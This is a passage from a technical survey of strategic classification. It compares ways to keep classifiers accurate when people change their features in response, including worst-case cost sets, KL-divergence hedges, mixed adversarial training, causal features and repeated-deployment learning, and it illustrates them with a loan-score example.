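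Training alternates between finding the worst cost and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss under it. This is only sure to reach the best weights if the loss is convex in β, and it isn't, because a qualified person's loss falls as k grows. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld fix this by adding a penalty λk, where λ is at least the share of qualified people. If λ equals that share, the penalty amounts to k for each qualified person, whose loss becomes

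max{0, 1 − β·x − k} + k = max{k, 1 − β·x},

which is convex.

However, this fix undoes much of the hedge. With the penalty, a qualified person's loss never falls when she can move further, which was already true of an unqualified person's loss. The worst-case cost is therefore always the lowest one in the set, and the method amounts to training against a single pessimistic guess, with an extra penalty on k. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld themselves warn that deliberately cautious guesses can fail. In the score example, the penalised method assumes b = 3 and sets the bar at 8, which risks an error of 20%. Without the penalty, the hinge loss sets the bar at 7, but in general the training could then get stuck at worse weights.

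Their guarantee is that, with high probability, the error under every cost in the set is at most the lowest achievable worst-case loss (including the penalty), plus terms that shrink like 1/√T and 1/√n for T training steps and n cases. This limit can be loose because the hinge loss also counts correct decisions that are close to the boundary. In the score example, the lowest worst-case hinge loss is 0.2 even without the penalty, twice the actual worst error of 10%.

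The guarantee still holds if costs change after deployment but stay within the set. It doesn't cover costs outside the set, although Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that performance would decline gradually there. They didn't run experiments, so we don't know how much accuracy this hedge would lose on real data.

### A radius around the predicted population

A designer may be unable to say which part of the response model is wrong. Xue and Sun therefore guard against every distribution map that stays within a KL divergence of ρ from the predicted one, for every classifier. That is an infinite collection, but the worst risk of a classifier over all of it comes down to a minimum over one number μ:

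min over μ ≥ 0 of { μ · log E[exp(ℓ/μ)] + μρ }.

Here ℓ is the loss and E is the average over the *predicted* population. The exponential gives extra weight to high-loss cases. A larger radius ρ leads to a smaller μ, which makes the weights more extreme. Training alternates between finding the best classifier for a given μ and the best μ for that classifier.

If the loss only counts errors, this hedge never changes which classifier is best. For a classifier with a predicted error rate p, the average in the formula is 1 − p + p·exp(1/μ), which depends only on p and increases with it. With a radius of 0.005, a predicted error of 10% has a worst case of about 13%, and a predicted error of zero stays at zero. A designer who believes that b = 1 will keep the bar at 6 however large the radius is. The hedge can change the choice only with graded losses, such as the cross-entropy loss, which penalises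 a confident mistake more than a hesitant one.

If the true map is within the radius, the true risk is at most the computed worst risk. The excess risk is then roughly proportional to the square root of ρ times the variance of the loss at the truly best classifier. Xue and Sun state the second result on the condition that the model is accurate enough at the *chosen* classifier. That condition can't be sufficient, because a model that wrongly predicts a terrible result for the best classifier will lead the designer to avoid it, even if the model is perfect everywhere else.

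Xue and Sun suggest two ways to set the radius. A designer who can list plausible distribution maps can train classifiers with different radii and pick the smallest radius that covers all the maps at the resulting classifier. A designer with a little data from actual use can instead try several radii and keep the one that performs best on that data.

They tested the first way on credit records, using a logistic classifier to predict defaults. Simulated applicants could change three of nine features. The designer assumed that applicants would shift each one by 0.5 times its weight in the classifier, but the true multiple could be anywhere in a range around 0.5. The wider this range, the more the hedge improved on the ordinary optimum's worst result. The chosen radii gave a good part of this improvement without making the classifier too cautious.

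In a second test, the model treated seven features as fixed although people could change them. The ordinary optimum did better when the model was right, but the hedged classifier did better in the worst case when the model was moderately or badly wrong. On artificial data with two groups, hedging narrowed the gap between the majority and the minority but raised the average loss.

### Mixing opponents

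Planning for the worst case can be wasteful if one response is much more likely than the others. Ehrenberg and colleagues let the designer train against an expected opponent with probability 1 − ε and against a different, randomly chosen opponent with probability ε. They tested this on image classifiers whose attackers had particular aims. In the simplest version, an attacker wants the classifier to mistake each category for one specific other category, such as dogs for trucks.

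An ordinary adversarially trained network averaged 69.9% accuracy against attackers with a single target per category. Training against the known attacker raised accuracy by an average of 6 to 10 points, depending on how hard the attacker was to stop. Mixing in other attackers reduced this gain, but the network still beat the adversarially trained one when ε was 0.8, even against the hardest attacker. A larger ε improved accuracy against the worst unexpected attacker, but even a network trained on all attackers equally did worse than the adversarially trained one.

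A designer may know only what sort of mistake the attacker wants. Ehrenberg and colleagues studied this case with CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles. They compared attackers who want an image mistaken for another class in the same group with attackers who want it mistaken for a class in the other group. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network, in per cent.

| Trained against an attacker who wants | No attacker | Mistakes within groups | Mistakes between groups | Any mistake |
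| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes within groups | 78.9 | 52.5 | – | 40.7 |
| Mistakes between groups | 85.1 | – | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Any mistake (adversarial training) | 79.8 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

A defence specialised for attackers who want mistakes between groups gains 6 points if the designer is right about the attacker and loses 12 if the attacker will take any mistake. If these are the only two possibilities, the specialised defence is worth using when the designer is more than about 67% likely to be right. For mistakes within groups, the gain is 3 points and the loss is 5, so the designer has to be more than about 62% likely to be right.

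Mixing can also leave the classifier unchanged. Suppose the designer in the score example thinks there is an 80% chance that b is 1 and a 20% chance that it is 3. The bar with the lowest average error is still 6, and the error is still 20% if b is 3. The best bar moves only when the chance that b is 3 exceeds one half, and then it jumps to 8. So adding unlikely responses to the training data doesn't guarantee any protection against them.

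### Features that cause the outcome

A designer can also choose features for which the size of the response matters less. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that cause the outcome from features that are only correlated with it. For example, a higher income makes an applicant more likely to repay a loan, but a degree may be associated with repayment only because family background affects both. Getting a degree would then make an applicant look like a better borrower without making her more likely to repay.

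A classifier's expected cross-entropy loss after people respond can be split into three parts. Let f be the probability predicted by the classifier trained on old data, f* the probability predicted by the best classifier for the new population, and g the true probability given the causal features and the hidden factor.

- Incomplete-information error, E[KL(g‖f*)], arises because even the best classifier can't see the hidden factor.
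- Transfer error, E[g log(f*/f) + (1 − g) log((1 − f*)/(1 − f))], arises because the old classifier isn't the best one for the new population.
- The remaining part is the randomness of the outcome itself.

If the classifier uses only causal features, the transfer error is zero. The relationship between income and repayment, for example, stays the same however many people raise their income, so the best classifier for the old population is also best for the new one. The loss is then at most H(U) + H(Y|X), where H(U) is the entropy of the hidden factor and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the outcome given the features. If the classifier uses all features, the transfer error has no upper limit. A classifier that is almost certain that graduates repay will have very large losses if people who later default start getting degrees.

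A limit on the loss doesn't make the classifier useful, though. If the hidden factor is like a fair coin, H(U) alone is 0.69, which is the loss from always predicting a 50% chance.

The stronger result is for outcomes without randomness. Góis and colleagues prove that a causal classifier can then make no errors if everyone can move far enough. In a version of the score example, suppose that raising a score makes a person genuinely better qualified, and that an applicant is qualified if her score plus a hidden factor between −1 and 1 is at least 5. Anyone at 6 or above is qualified whatever her hidden factor, and anyone below 4 is not. With the bar at 6 and b = 2, everyone between 4 and 6 moves up to 6 and is then qualified, so the error is zero. The error is also zero for any larger b, so the designer doesn't need to know b exactly. But if the hidden factor is evenly spread, the classifier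 wrongly rejects 2.5% of the population when b = 1 and 10% when nobody moves.

Simulations with one causal and one non-causal feature were consistent with the theorem. When people could move further than was assumed in training, the classifier that used only the causal feature still made no errors, provided it had been trained for large enough moves. The classifier that used both features made errors.

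The argument fails if people can fake a causal feature, since inflating the income on a form doesn't help anyone repay. It also fails if the designer is wrong about which features are causal, or has too little data to learn the relationship at the feature values people move to. And when people respond as originally predicted, dropping non-causal features can lose useful information. In the Kenyan phone experiment, a strict causal rule would have left almost nothing to predict income from, because making more calls is unlikely to raise anyone's income.

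### Learning from repeated deployment

A designer who can change the classifier after seeing how people respond can do better than one who picks a compromise bar and keeps it. Suppose b is somewhere between 1 and 3 and the same for everyone, and the designer learns after each decision whether the applicant was qualified. The best bar is then between 6 and 8, so the designer starts at 7. The designer raises the bar after accepting an unqualified applicant and lowers it after rejecting a qualified one, each time moving to the middle of the remaining range. Each mistake halves that range. After three mistakes, the error is at most 1.25%, compared with up to 10% for a bar that stays at 7.

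Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, extend this idea to other classifiers and to people who can move different, unknown distances. They assume that one classifier in a finite set makes no errors. If the designer sees each person's original features in advance, the method works as follows:

1. For each remaining classifier, compute how far this person would have to move to be accepted.
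2. Deploy the classifier for which this distance is the median.
3. If it wrongly rejects a qualified person, she couldn't move that far, so discard every classifier that would require at least that distance.
4. If it wrongly accepts an unqualified person, discard every classifier that would require at most that distance.

Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining classifiers, so with 1,000 candidates there are at most nine mistakes.

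If the designer sees the original features only after choosing the classifier, the designer can make 999 mistakes. Suppose each candidate accepts a different single point. If an unqualified person is already at the point the chosen classifier accepts, the mistake rules out only that classifier. However, it takes around a million people to force that many mistakes on a designer who chooses at random among the remaining candidates, and the expected number of mistakes grows at most with the square root of the number of people. If a fixed distance doesn't describe people's possible moves, the number of mistakes can grow almost in proportion to the number of candidates, even when the designer sees everything.

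A designer who knows every possible move can still make many mistakes. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) assumes this knowledge and shows that if people in some position can move to any of Δ others, any method that doesn't use randomness may still make a number of mistakes proportional to Δ.

For linear classifiers, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, study a designer who never sees anyone's original features or costs. After each decision, the designer learns only the changed features and the true label. They measure success by *Stackelberg regret*:

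the total loss of the classifiers used − the total loss of the best single classifier, with everyone responding to that classifier instead.

Their algorithm's average regret per person approaches zero. This requires that people care about the score itself, that only unqualified people respond, and that the cost of moving grows faster than linearly with distance, as squared distance does. Under these conditions, the loss is convex in the weights. If qualified people also responded, the loss generally wouldn't be convex, which is the same problem that led Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld to add their penalty.

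Ordinary regret compares classifiers on data that people have already changed, and can be badly misleading. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, prove that in the worst case, keeping ordinary regret low can lead to high Stackelberg regret, and keeping Stackelberg regret low can lead to high ordinary regret. In the earlier example where a tenth of people never move, the bar at 7 has no Stackelberg regret, but a bar at 5 looks better on the recorded data.

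*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* distinguishes this one-person-at-a-time learning from learning in batches, and cites 2023 work by Lechner, Urner and Ben-David as an example of batch learning. According to Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, the designer in that work deploys several classifiers in turn to learn who can move where, without assuming that people make best responses. But Shao and colleagues point out that the work counts every manipulation as an error, even when the decision is correct. By that standard, the bar at 7 makes an error on every qualified applicant who has to climb to reach it, and these applicants make up 20% of the population.

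The methods of Shao, Dong and their colleagues expose real people to mistakes, and they also require everyone's true label, including the labels of people the classifier rejects. A bank doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In the score example, it would notice only wrongful acceptances, so it would raise a cutoff that was too low but never lower one that was too high.

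People who return may also behave differently because they know the designer is learning. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) applies Dong and colleagues' setting to a single agent who comes back every round, such as a tutoring school that prepares students for exams. Such an agent may have reason to accept a worse result now to get an easier classifier later.

### When today's rule changes tomorrow's costs

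Learning the costs also takes for granted that they stay the same long enough to be useful. Alhanouti and colleagues, whose example of test-optional admissions came up earlier, model a college that chooses one rule this year and another next year. This year's rule β determines a set Ω(β) of possible costs for next year. The college minimises

R₀(β) + the maximum over ω in Ω(β) of [the minimum over β′ of R_ω(β′)],

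where R₀ is the loss under this year's known costs and R_ω the loss under next year's. Next year's rule β′ comes last because the college will know the new costs by then. The hedge is therefore in the first rule, which has to leave the college in a good position whatever the costs turn out to be.

A simulation based on real statistics on test scores and extracurricular activities compared two rules for judging applicants. One rule took into account its effect on how hard manipulation would be later, and the other ignored that effect. In the first year, the forward-looking rule misjudged 26.8 of every 100 applicants, compared with 25.9 for the other rule. In the second year, it misjudged 7.4, compared with 23.7. Most of the improvement came from making manipulation harder. In the second year, 2.5 of every 100 applicants manipulated their features under the forward-looking rule, compared with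 18.3 under the other.

These large gains depend on an assumption about how a feature's weight affects how hard it is to manipulate. In the simulation, giving a feature more weight can make it easier to manipulate, but in the admissions example that motivates the model, test preparation became cheaper when tests counted for less. A college that got the direction wrong could make next year's manipulation easier while trying to prevent it.

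### One deployment or many

For a one-off deployment, such as the rules for a national exam, the most direct remedy is to state a range for the response and compare candidate classifiers at both ends. This requires no probabilities, and the designer can see the trade-off in advance, as in the table of bars. Adding causal features helps when people can change them only by really improving. Mixing suits a designer who has good reason to expect one kind of response and can tolerate a bad result if another occurs. It is a poor choice against attackers who look for the weakest point, and adversarial training is a safer defence against them. A KL radius is harder to justify for a single deployment, because setting it requires either a list of plausible responses or data from actual use.

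Learning is the better option when the classifier is deployed repeatedly, provided that mistakes do little harm and the designer soon finds out about them. The designer can start with the hedged classifier and narrow the range as evidence comes in. A mail provider can do this within days, since users report spam and retrieve legitimate messages from the spam folder. A lender may wait years to see who defaults, and by then the costs may have changed. Even if the lender updates its rule every month, each version is close to a one-off deployment and needs its own hedge.
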